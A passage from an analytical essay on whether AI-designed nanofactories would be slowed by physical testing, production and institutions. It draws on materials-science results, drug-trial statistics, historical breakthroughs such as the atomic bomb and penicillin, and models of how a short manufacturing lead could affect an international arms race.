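He doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, though very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Both views make sense if researchers can run any number of projects at once but can't shorten the longest one. If the longest takes five years, 100 years of progress and 1,000 years of progress both take at least five years.

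Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) predicts slower progress than Amodei does, because of institutions and laws. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* disagreed with him in the other direction, and didn't see how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but researchers would also have to invent and test any workaround.

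### Getting more out of each experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that experiments are necessary but argues that a superhuman AI could run them faster and more efficiently, do many at once and choose better ones.

Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose one of a machine's 1,000 parts is faulty. Checking the parts one by one takes about 500 tests on average. An engineer who can devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining parts needs only ten. But no engineer, however intelligent, could guarantee finding the fault with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results, too few to distinguish 1,000 parts.

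*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. As evidence that minds can do a lot with little data, it describes people recognising about 75 per cent of faces in pictures of only 12 by 14 pixels. However, those people had already seen thousands of faces, while the designer of the first molecular machines would have no such experience.

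Running tests in parallel is more promising for the owner of a nanofactory. According to *Think Twice*, laboratory robots can already perform 1,536 chemical experiments at once. An owner with cheap test equipment could check all 1,000 parts at the same time and find the faulty one in a single round, so production capacity would make up for a lack of intelligence.

Smaller experiments can also be faster. *Think Twice* proposes dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of 10 micrometres takes about 1.4 thousandths of a second, and a fall from the tower takes more than 2,000 times as long. Tests of molecular machines could be faster too. A bearing that turned a million times a second would complete a billion turns in 17 minutes, while one in an ordinary motor, at 50 turns a second, would need almost eight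 months.

Some reliability tests can't be sped up. An owner could run a million copies of a pump for an hour, which adds up to 114 years of operation. If failures happen at random, as with radiation damage, this is about as informative as running one pump after another for 114 years. But if damage builds up slowly, the test shows only what happens in a pump's first hour of use.

### Whether simulation can find unknown problems

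A good enough simulator would make many trials unnecessary. In 2004, Phoenix and selenite0 disagreed about how far engineers could rely on simulation. Phoenix thought simulations would predict the first fabricator's mechanical properties within known limits, so engineers could start on the nanofactory before the fabricator was finished and overdesign the factory a little to allow for the uncertainty. selenite0 replied that simulations can't identify "unknown unknowns", which he considered the biggest problems in any new technology.

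Overdesign works when engineers know what might vary. For example, if they aren't sure how much heat the factory will produce, they can provide extra cooling. Overdesign is much less useful against a problem nobody has thought of.

In research on building diamond by mechanosynthesis, simulations exposed some design faults but could not settle how reliably a tool would work. Theorists in the Nanofactory Collaboration simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. They found that two tools that touched tip to tip would fuse, and that a tool that brushed against its neighbour could pick up hydrogen and become useless. The simulations also predicted that the best version would fail to leave its carbon behind in four out of five attempts. A later, more advanced simulation predicted success every time, and only an experiment could show which prediction was right.

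Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham never got that far in its experiments. In ten months of work on diamond, the group obtained only a few poor images of the surface, so it would have had no way of checking where an atom had landed. Because diamond is so hard, the researchers had to move a damaged microscope tip to a metal sample to repair it, then move it back. They switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with. The simulations hadn't shown the problems with diamond because they modelled the tool and the surface, but not the microscope.

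A computational physicist who reviewed this history in 2023 guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. The physicist thought AI would help, but researchers would still have to order parts, prepare samples and wait for slow simulations. Part of the review looks dated, because the Ottawa team has since placed carbon pairs fairly reliably, though on silicon rather than diamond.

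In the discussion that followed, one reader thought the current rate was the wrong guide and asked what a million superintelligent researchers could do in a few years with a cooperative country working for them. The reader put the chance of something like a nanofactory at roughly 50 per cent. The physicist expected laboratory work to slow the researchers down, since human assistants work at human speed and an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. The reader thought building one might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, but neither had much evidence for these numbers.

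The head of a molecular nanotechnology company gave a more specific reason for doubt. The computing time for calculations accurate enough to predict these reactions grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system with ten times as many electrons takes ten million times as long. With faster methods, the same increase takes only 1,000 to 10,000 times as long, but the errors can be larger than the energy differences that matter. Chemists can correct the faster methods using measurements, but almost nobody has measured diamond-like machines, whereas AlphaFold was trained on a huge collection of measured proteins.

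A critic answered that a superintelligence might find patterns that people had missed in the existing data, or stick to cases that are easier to calculate. The second suggestion seems more promising. Even the company head thinks fast methods are good enough for large, stiff parts that move slowly, because their motion is unlikely to break chemical bonds. Designers might therefore need far fewer experiments to learn how a gear turns than to learn how to build one, which could still take many.

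Another participant in these debates thought AI was unlikely to speed up the development of nanotechnology more than tenfold. Early systems would probably need very pure feedstock and break down often, so engineers would need several generations of designs. Checking the results would also be slow, because microscopes that can image atoms are extremely sensitive to vibration. At ten times the normal speed, a 30-year programme would take three years. Finishing it in three days would require a speedup of more than 3,600 times, including all the waiting. Amodei's figure for biology is also about tenfold, but both figures are guesses.

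Most of this debate is about inventing the nanofactory. Once someone has one, the shortage of data should become much less serious, because its owners could build enormous numbers of test pieces and use the results to correct their simulator. They would still need instruments to measure the results, and since Phoenix's factory has very few sensors, these might be among the first things worth designing.

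### Predicted materials and real ones

In materials science, design has become much easier than testing. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and released the 380,000 that seemed most likely to be possible to make. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by the time GNoME's results were published.

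That is about one in 3,000, but it isn't a success rate, because most of the others had not been tried. The same paper cites a more worrying 2024 review by Cheetham and Seshadri, which found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed crystals failed at least one of three criteria: being new, being possible to make with current technology, and being useful.

One reason is that the usual calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of silica. A large database lists 21 forms of silica as stable or very nearly stable, but cristobalite, a common real form, isn't among them.

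Prein and colleagues trained a model to predict which crystals a laboratory could make. They applied it to 4.4 million candidates and, after several rounds of filtering, tried to make 24. Eight stuck to their crucibles, so the team couldn't analyse them. Seven of the other 16 matched the prediction, and one of these was completely new. The experiments took three days. In an earlier attempt, the team used a model based only on chemical composition, and none of its nine suggestions worked. Better prediction therefore seems to have avoided many failed experiments, although most of the successes closely resembled known compounds.

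More recent AI models are still better at proposing materials than at saying how to make them. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, models try to find materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of the seven models tested, with an average of four new materials per run that passed the computer checks. Only one of its materials had a plausible recipe, and none of the other six models' materials had one. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) also finds that AI-generated crystals have largely not been confirmed by experiment, and recommends using failed attempts to improve the next predictions.

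A nanofactory might avoid part of this problem. Chemists usually make these crystals by heating powders together, and many predicted structures never form that way. A machine that placed each atom wouldn't depend on the right powders or furnace temperature, but it would need a workable order for placing the atoms. The finished material would also still have to be stable and work as intended.

### The A-Lab dispute

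Robots can speed up the experiments themselves. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, a robot laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. It ran for 17 days and performed 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

A-Lab identified its products by scattering X-rays off the powder and comparing the pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all the claimed successes, including two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random, and the two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman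 and colleagues thought two thirds of the products were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the team's leaders, conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a human could analyze the samples better. The team later checked the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of 40 identifications and call the other four inconclusive. They also explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science.

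If the new analysis is right, the robots made most of the reported materials, but the claim to have discovered dozens of new ones was wrong. The experiments took 17 days, but it took about two years to work out what they had produced. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. A nanofactory's owners would have good reason to do the same, since a million tests a day would be of little use if they could trust only a few of the results.

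### Testing drugs on patients

AI can design a drug on a computer, but the drug still has to go through trials in people. Amodei notes that these trials often take years, partly because of bureaucracy but largely because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives.

The statistics support him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups, researchers need roughly

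16/d² patients in each group

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the usual spread between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. If d is 1, each needs only 16. A much better drug can therefore prove itself in a much smaller trial, but testing its safety may still require many people. Researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

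A smaller trial isn't always shorter. If an illness takes five years to develop, researchers need about five years to find out whether a drug prevents it, unless they can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Amodei considers such signs especially important for drugs against ageing, which would otherwise take decades to test. He thinks the whole process could take about a year for drugs that work very well.

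Companies could also test more drugs at once. If each of 20 drugs had an independent one in ten chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 88 per cent. But 20 trials need 20 times as many patients as one, and a nanofactory can't increase the number of patients available.

### How many trials must follow one another

When thinking is very fast, the time needed to develop a product is roughly the number of successive rounds of testing multiplied by the length of each round. The number of rounds depends on how many faults the simulator has missed and how many of the remaining faults each round reveals. In an invented example, engineers correct every fault they see before the next round:

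| Faults the simulator missed | Rounds if each reveals half of the remaining faults | Rounds if each reveals only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |

If a better simulator reduces the number of faults missed in a design from 1,000 to 10, the amount of physical testing it saves depends on how many faults each round of tests can reveal. It saves only six rounds if each round reveals half of the remaining faults, but 990 if each fault hides the next, because then each round reveals only one.

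The length of a round can matter even more. A thousand rounds take less than three years if each lasts a day, as it might for a small pump, but four rounds take four years if each lasts a year, as it might for a medical robot. The owners of a nanofactory could therefore develop many simple machines with a mediocre simulator and a lot of prototypes. For products that work inside patients, an accurate simulator would probably help them more than extra factories or faster designers.

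## What slowed earlier breakthroughs, including organisation and regulation

Nobody can yet measure how long a nanofactory's products would take to develop, but historians know a good deal about what delayed earlier breakthroughs. The atomic bomb, penicillin, the electric factory and the mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 are documented well enough for a rough relaxation test, in which we estimate what people could have done sooner with more factories, better designs or more talent.

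### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945

The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the atomic bomb from 1942 to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Most of the money went to producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. At the start, nobody had more than tiny amounts of either.

| Where the money went | Share of cost |
|---|---|
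| Oak Ridge, mainly producing uranium | 63% |
| Hanford, producing plutonium | 21% |
| Special materials and heavy water | 7% |
| Los Alamos, designing the bombs | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |

Los Alamos cost about a twentieth as much as the two big production sites, so on cost alone, production looks like the only constraint that mattered.

The dates are less one-sided. Engineers had finished the uranium bomb by early May 1945 except for its uranium, the last of which was ready in late July. With plenty of uranium, they could have had the bomb about three months sooner. They might have saved even more time, since designers have little reason to finish long before the material is due.

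The plutonium bomb had a design problem that extra plutonium could not have solved. In 1944 Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium, and measurements showed that it behaved differently from the tiny samples physicists had studied before, so the bomb they had planned would not work. The laboratory dropped that design in July 1944, reorganised itself around a more difficult one and tested it in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

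This was the sort of unknown unknown that selenite0 later warned Phoenix about. Designers needed reactor-made plutonium to discover the problem, so a larger experimental reactor a year earlier might have revealed it sooner, in which case more production would have sped up the design.

Once both designs were ready, production again limited the number of bombs. By August 1945 the project had made four devices, one of which it never used. Brookings puts the average cost per device at $5 billion in 1996 prices, but most of that paid for plants that could keep producing, so each further bomb would cost far less.

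The government made sure money and permission caused little delay. It spent about half a billion dollars on each of two uranium plants that used different methods, because nobody knew which would work better. A private company would probably have waited to find out. Even so, the whole project up to August 1945 cost less than a third of what the country spent on tanks.

### Penicillin, 1928 to 1944

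Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould in his London laboratory killed bacteria, but he couldn't purify the substance responsible, penicillin. Few people worked on it for the next ten years. In 1939 Howard Florey's team at Oxford began studying it, and in early 1941 they treated their first patient, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved, then died after the penicillin ran out.

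Hardly anybody was working on the problem in the 1930s, so factories had nothing to make and were not the limit. If a few more chemists had taken an interest in 1930, they might have saved most of a decade, much as in Amodei's example of CRISPR.

After 1941, the lack of a good production method was the main limit on penicillin. The Oxford team grew the mould in shallow vessels, where it formed a layer on the surface, so making more penicillin required many more vessels. Britain couldn't easily pay for a large plant during the war, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*, and British companies handed their research to the Americans.

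National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* describes how Florey and the biochemist Norman Heatley flew to the United States in July 1941 and soon reached a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Researchers there found that corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of processing maize, fed the mould very well. They also found a more productive strain on a melon from a local market. The mould could grow throughout the liquid in deep tanks that workers stirred and supplied with air. Pfizer, which had used similar tanks to make citric acid, opened a plant with 14 deep tanks in a former Brooklyn ice factory in March 1944.

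HistoryNet gives the American output. A unit of penicillin weighs about 0.6 millionths of a gram, so the totals are small in weight:

| Year | Units | Approximate weight of pure penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 billion | 13 kilograms |
| 1944 | 1,633 billion | 1 tonne |
| 1945 | 7,052 billion | 4 tonnes |

MIT Technology Review gives a slightly lower total for 1945, just over 6.8 trillion units. TIME's *Science* page reported in the summer of 1944 that American plants had made 100 billion units that May, 250 times as much as a year before. Output had therefore doubled about every six and a half weeks, even though fermentation tanks cannot make more tanks. Manufacturers could expand this quickly because the quantities were tiny compared with the industry that supplied the tanks, and because better strains raised the yield of each tank. Growth soon slowed, from 78-fold between 1943 and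 1944 to about fourfold the year after.

Organisation helped a good deal. Ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the heads of several drug companies agreed to work with the government, the universities and one another. More than twenty companies eventually joined, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic*. By 1944 they could meet the armed forces' needs.

Raw intelligence seems to have helped less with penicillin than one might expect. Chemists tried to make the drug without mould, and in 1944 Florey reported progress. But nobody completed a practical laboratory synthesis until 1957, and companies kept using mould even after that. Good engineering and a strain of mould found by luck on a melon did more to increase production.

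### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

Electric motors spread far more slowly. A factory probably first used one to drive a machine in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Yet around 1900 motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, a figure from the economic historian Paul David cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In a 1990 paper, David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet made businesses much more productive.

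His explanation concerns factory layout. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep everything close to it, according to History News Network. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

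At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Devine describes a textile mill in Connecticut where a single motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895. Owners later used one motor for each group of machines, and eventually one for each machine. This last change finally let them put everything on a single floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work and shut down one department without stopping the others.

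The gains came with these new layouts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that for about thirty years before 1919, the amount American manufacturing produced from the same labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by over 5 per cent a year. In the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

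Owners had a sensible reason to wait, because many of their old plants still worked. In an invented example, an old plant costs $1 million a year to run and a new electric one would cost $800,000. If the new plant costs $4 million to build and the owner pays 10 per cent interest, the interest is $400,000 a year, twice the saving. If the plant costs only $1 million to build, the interest falls to $100,000 and the owner should replace the old plant at once. Cheap factories could therefore remove much of this kind of delay.

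Layout is only part of the explanation. Wengenroth (1993) points out in *How They Won the Market* that electricity could hardly compete on the cost of energy where steam was already in place. David and Wright note that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because changes in the law let power companies escape control by town governments and build regional networks. They also give a good deal of weight to wages. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than ten years before, which gave owners a stronger reason to save labour.

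A larger supply of motors in 1900 would therefore have changed little, while cheaper power and cheaper new buildings might have brought the gains forward by many years. Other critics doubted that computers would follow the same path. David had stressed in *Computer and Dynamo* that such transitions depend on circumstances, but he later defended the comparison with further evidence. Steam seems to have been slow too. The IMF (2025) cites research by the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's nineteenth-century gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

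### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, finalised the design of its vaccine two days later. According to Gigafact, the US regulator authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| From the sequence to a finished design | 2 |
| Making the first batch | 25 |
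| Preparing the first trial | 38 |
| Trials and authorisation | 277 |

Making the design and the first batch instantly would have saved 27 of these 342 days, or about 8 per cent. Trials and authorisation took four fifths of the time.

The two days are also a little misleading, because Moderna started with a method that worked and changed the sequence. Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna timeline* lists earlier trials of mRNA vaccines against influenza and other viruses, and government scientists had already learned how to stabilise the key protein of a related coronavirus. The vaccine is probably the best historical example of what Drexler hoped design-ahead would achieve, although engineers had tested most parts of the method in people before they needed it.

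The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. By the end of the analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had caught Covid-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group, according to Wikipedia. The researchers had to wait for these infections. The expected number of cases is roughly

people in the trial × infection rate × time

so with twice as many volunteers, they could have collected the same number of cases in about half the time. But the regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and a larger trial couldn't shorten that.

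Early funding also saved time. Just over a week after Moderna had its design, an international foundation agreed to pay for making the vaccine, Clinical Trials Arena reports. Governments later paid companies to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so failed trials would have meant throwing the doses away.

Once the trials succeeded, production became the main limit. Giving everyone in the world two doses would have required about 16 billion. In 2021, Moderna shipped around 800 million, and Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine was similar, made about 3 billion. Doses were so scarce that some people waited up to 12 weeks for their second so that more people at high risk could get a first. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received any Covid-19 vaccine. In rich countries, the remaining difficulty by then was mostly persuading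 people to take it.

### How much instant factories would have helped

Suppose that in each case somebody could have built any factory instantly and almost for free, provided engineers already knew how to design it. The savings in the last column are rough guesses:

| Case | What caused delay first | What caused delay next | Time saved by instant factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Producing fissile material | Designing the plutonium bomb | About three months |
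| Penicillin | Too few people working on it | Finding a production method, then building plants | Several months, perhaps a year |
| Electric factories | Expensive power and old plants that still worked | Learning new layouts | Possibly ten years or more |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Trials in people | Production and distribution | A month before authorisation, but up to a year for people in poor countries |

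Factories would have helped least before people knew what to make and most when many people were waiting for a finished product. The exception is electrification, where owners knew roughly what to build well before they thought it worth paying for. The three-month figure for the bomb could also be too low, because engineers learned to design the plants by building them.

### People and institutions

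In all four cases, somebody also had to grant permission, raise money, train workers or change how an organisation ran. This is a fourth constraint, which more factories, designs or intelligence may not ease. It can be hard to separate from testing. A rule requiring two months of safety data adds no delay if scientists would have wanted the data anyway, but if the application then waits three weeks for a meeting, the institution has caused that delay.

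In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect this constraint to set the pace for AI. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and predict that its effects on the economy will take decades. In their four-stage account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as one of a product.

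The same reasoning would apply to a nanofactory with few changes. The machine would correspond to the method and the designs to the products, but its owners would still depend on customers and institutions for the other two stages.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, adds that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving itself. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks. According to the guide, AI also often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside limits keep the slow parts slow. This is close to Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument, with permits and meetings as the weak links.

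They warn that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that millions of people may have access to a tool without using it much. They report that nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users tried them on a given day.

That figure supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, because it chose the right model automatically. Most people had been held back by having to choose a model from a menu, not by habits that take years to change. The guide also points out that ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in two months, then took about a year to reach 200 million. But that slowdown was temporary, since OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

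The number of users doesn't show whether organisations have changed. The mill in Connecticut already had its motors in 1895, but the large gains came a quarter of a century later.

### Cautious users and eager ones

The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most conservative. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes software that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, which is a good reason for hospitals to be slow. But many doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients while hospitals were still discussing such tools.

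The two sides cite very different numbers for doctors' use of chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. "Clinical decisions" is a much looser description than a second opinion on a diagnosis, and neither number measures how often a chatbot's answer changed what a doctor did.

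A better way to settle the disagreement is to ask how many people have to adopt a technology before it matters. The atomic bomb needed only one customer. One laboratory can likewise use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for others, and the AI Futures Project expects most of the important effects to come from AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. But a national health system improves only when thousands of hospitals change, much as electrification needed tens of thousands of factory owners to decide separately that rebuilding was worthwhile.

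Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in a 2026 newsletter essay, noting that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. The AI Futures Project concedes in turn that industry has more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that a technology may have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

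### War, profit and authoritarian states

Three of the four breakthroughs happened in an emergency, and only those three moved quickly once people took them seriously. Fear of losing a war got rival drug companies to share their methods within days. It also let the US government pay for two uranium plants when one might have been enough. In the pandemic, governments paid for doses they might have had to throw away.

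Emergencies mainly removed delays over money and permission, and did much less to reduce delays from physical tests. The vaccine researchers still had to wait for infections, and the bomb designers still had to wait for plutonium from a reactor. Emergencies can also cause shortages. In Britain, the war used up the money for a penicillin plant, and in the United States, penicillin researchers sometimes had to compete with the Manhattan Project for equipment.

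High profits can work in a similar way. In the example of the old steam-powered plant, the owner waits because the saving is only half the interest on a new building. If rising wages make the saving three times as large, rebuilding immediately becomes profitable. A nanofactory's owners might offer customers much larger savings than that, so its products wouldn't necessarily spread as slowly as electric motors did. Profit helps less when the delay comes from a legal requirement or a neighbour's objection, although companies with a lot of money at stake often manage to change laws.

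Some governments can also overrule objections more easily than others. On a podcast, Davidson and William MacAskill of Forethought consider whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in expanding automated industry. They suggest that such a state might become the dominant industrial power even if another country builds advanced AI first.

The earlier estimates give some support to this. Denain and Rivière expect new robot factories to be built much faster in China than in most Western countries. Under Binder's formula for construction delays, a production system with a one-year payback time doubles in just under a year if new equipment takes six months to start work, but in about 20 months if it takes two years. If two countries with these delays started with equal capacity, the faster one would have four times the other's capacity after five years and about sixteen times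 after ten.

An authoritarian government could also hold down consumption so that more output went into new factories, which makes a large difference in Binder's model. But the fourfold gap assumes that the faster country builds what it needs and that what it builds works. The power to ignore local objections also lets officials ignore warnings about a bad design. Democracies can move quickly too when they feel threatened, as the United States did in 1942.

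### Breakthroughs that could not copy themselves

None of the four cases involved a general-purpose factory that could build copies of itself. Penicillin tanks and vaccine plants each made one product. Electricity had uses almost everywhere, but building another power station took thousands of people and hundreds of suppliers. The cases are all famous successes, so we can learn little from them about promising inventions that failed for lack of money, permission or a good enough design.

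Self-copying could remove one of the main reasons for slow adoption. An owner who wanted better steel could build a new steelworks and undercut existing steelmakers, rather than having to persuade them to rebuild their plants. Narayanan and Kapoor's last two stages would then involve far fewer separate decisions. The owner would still need land, power and buyers for the steel, and patients would still need to volunteer for trials of any new medicine.

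A manufacturing breakthrough might matter most for heavy goods. American industry increased penicillin production 250-fold within a year, partly because the total output still weighed so little. No existing industry could supply the equipment for a similar increase in steel, housing or electricity. A factory that made its own equipment might eventually achieve one, but these products also take up the most land and affect the most neighbours, so getting permission to build could take much longer than building.

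## When a short lead would become a decisive advantage

Every month that a nanofactory's owners spend on design, testing or permits gives their rivals a month to catch up. A week's lead might decide a war if the owners could use the machine at once, but if they needed a year to make anything useful, another country could have plenty of nanofactories of its own by then.

In his self-reproduction scenario, Hanson expects that the first company or military power to build a factory that copies itself will gain a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage depends on production costs just before the breakthrough. How suddenly it arrives depends on how long the factory takes to copy itself, how long a lead the first group has over others, and whether anyone has designs that make use of the lower costs.

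The advantage from a manufacturing breakthrough depends partly on what production cost beforehand, which people often overlook. Suppose a nanofactory makes equipment for $1 a kilogram. A rival that still pays $100 would need a budget 100 times as large to produce the same amount. If factories that made most of their own parts had already lowered the rival's cost to $2, it would need only twice the budget.

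### A seven-day lead

Suppose two countries each have enough land and power for a million nanofactories, which double every 12 hours. One country gets its first factory seven days before the other. That is time for 14 doublings, so when its rival has one factory, the leader has

2¹⁴ = 16,384 factories

The ratio of the leader's factories to the rival's stays the same while both countries keep doubling. The leader reaches a million factories on day 10, when the rival has 64, but the rival reaches a million on day 17. If useful products take six months to design, both countries will have all the factories they can run more than five months before either has anything new to make with them.

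More generally, with a lead L, a doubling time T and room for K factories in each country, the leader has 2^(L/T) factories for each of its rival's until it runs out of room. The rival draws level after a total time of

T × log₂K + L

Slower doubling therefore makes the advantage smaller but longer-lasting. With a one-year doubling time, a week's lead gives the leader 1.3 per cent more factories for about 20 years.

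| Doubling time | Designs | Leader's factories on day 7 | What the leader gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Ready in six months | 16,384 | Nothing lasting, since the rival draws level on day 17 |
| 12 hours | Ready on day 0 | 4,096, if it stops copying after six days | About 130 tonnes of products before the rival starts |
| 4 days | Ready on day 0 | 1, if it never copies | About 220 kilograms of products |
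| 1 year | Ready on day 0 | 1.01 | Almost nothing |

The weights are based on each factory making 4 kilograms every three hours, as in Phoenix's design. The four-day doubling time includes the time needed to make the solar collectors, to allow for selenite0's objection about support equipment. Even 130 tonnes is about the weight of two modern tanks, so a week's lead would matter far more for light products, such as sensors, than for heavy ones.

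Very fast designers would preserve the leader's advantage in the first case only if physical tests took up little of the six months. If the thinking took humans 162 days and the tests took 18, designers working 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in 23 minutes, but the product would still arrive on day 18, one day after the rival had caught up. If the tests took only two days, the leader would have a finished design five days before its rival had a factory.

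The leader might also keep its seven-day lead in design if both countries started designing when they got their first factory, but large projects rarely finish exactly on time. If each country's design time varied independently around six months, with a standard deviation of one month, the leader would finish first only about 57 per cent of the time. The rival could also start designing before it had a factory.

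### A gradual approach and an unstable race

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that designs prepared in advance, combined with fast copying, could let a state turn a breakthrough into a powerful military force at unprecedented speed.

Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty of design makes a more gradual path possible. He imagines twenty-five countries that share some results and withhold others. By the time one country has machines that can copy themselves from whatever they find around them, many others have machines that can copy themselves from prepared feedstock. Countries further behind can still make some of the machines on assembly lines, and every country keeps its old nuclear missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology. Production costs would already be low almost everywhere, so going by Hanson's list, the final step would be worth less.

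Yudkowsky doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because he expects races to become less stable as each group takes over the work of its suppliers and then of its researchers. Today, a laboratory that makes a battery 50 per cent better still needs years to get it into production, which gives rivals time to respond. If a country could rebuild all its equipment within minutes, the same result might start a military crisis. A short lead becomes dangerous when it is longer than the time needed to turn a new idea into a working product and put it into use. Yudkowsky accepts that countries might stay level by trading most of their improvements, but they would have to trust one another not to hold anything back.

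The Foresight Institute's blog post makes a less alarming prediction, that the governments that already have nuclear weapons will stay ahead throughout decades of development. These governments would have little reason to upset a world in which they are already powerful. They also watch for others trying to get ahead, and nanotechnology would make watching easier. This plausibly explains how strong countries might hold off weak ones, but not why the strong countries would trust each other.

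### Near equals

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, argues that molecular manufacturing would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. If both sides' factories double at the same rate, a country that starts one doubling late has half as many weapons as its rival. At the shortest copying time Gubrud considers, about 15 minutes, a country that waited an hour would be outnumbered 16 to one. He thinks an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so each government would want to start building as soon as it suspected the other had.

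Gubrud also expects pressure to strike first. As two fleets grow, their ships and satellites get closer together at sea and in orbit, and the side being attacked has less time to react.

The calculation of lost doublings assumes that both sides already have working weapon designs. If design will take another six months, an hour's delay in copying factories makes no difference. However, governments may not know how much their rivals have designed. Inspectors could probably find a million of Phoenix's factories by their power use, but a library of designs is only a set of files, which is harder to find. Each side might assume the other had many working designs and start an arms race when both had almost none.

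Gubrud doubts that any country would gain a decisive lead. Getting the technology a few years early would cost far more than getting it slightly later, so countries that couldn't afford a crash programme might not be far behind. Nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent for a long time, and leaders of democracies would hesitate to attack without provocation. He expects an arms race mainly because countries would fear such a lead.

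He also thought the world would have more time to adjust if nanofactories came before advanced AI. If AI came first, as now seems likely, it could quickly design products for the new factories. The change might then be too fast to control, although slow physical tests would leave more time.

### Outgrowing everyone else

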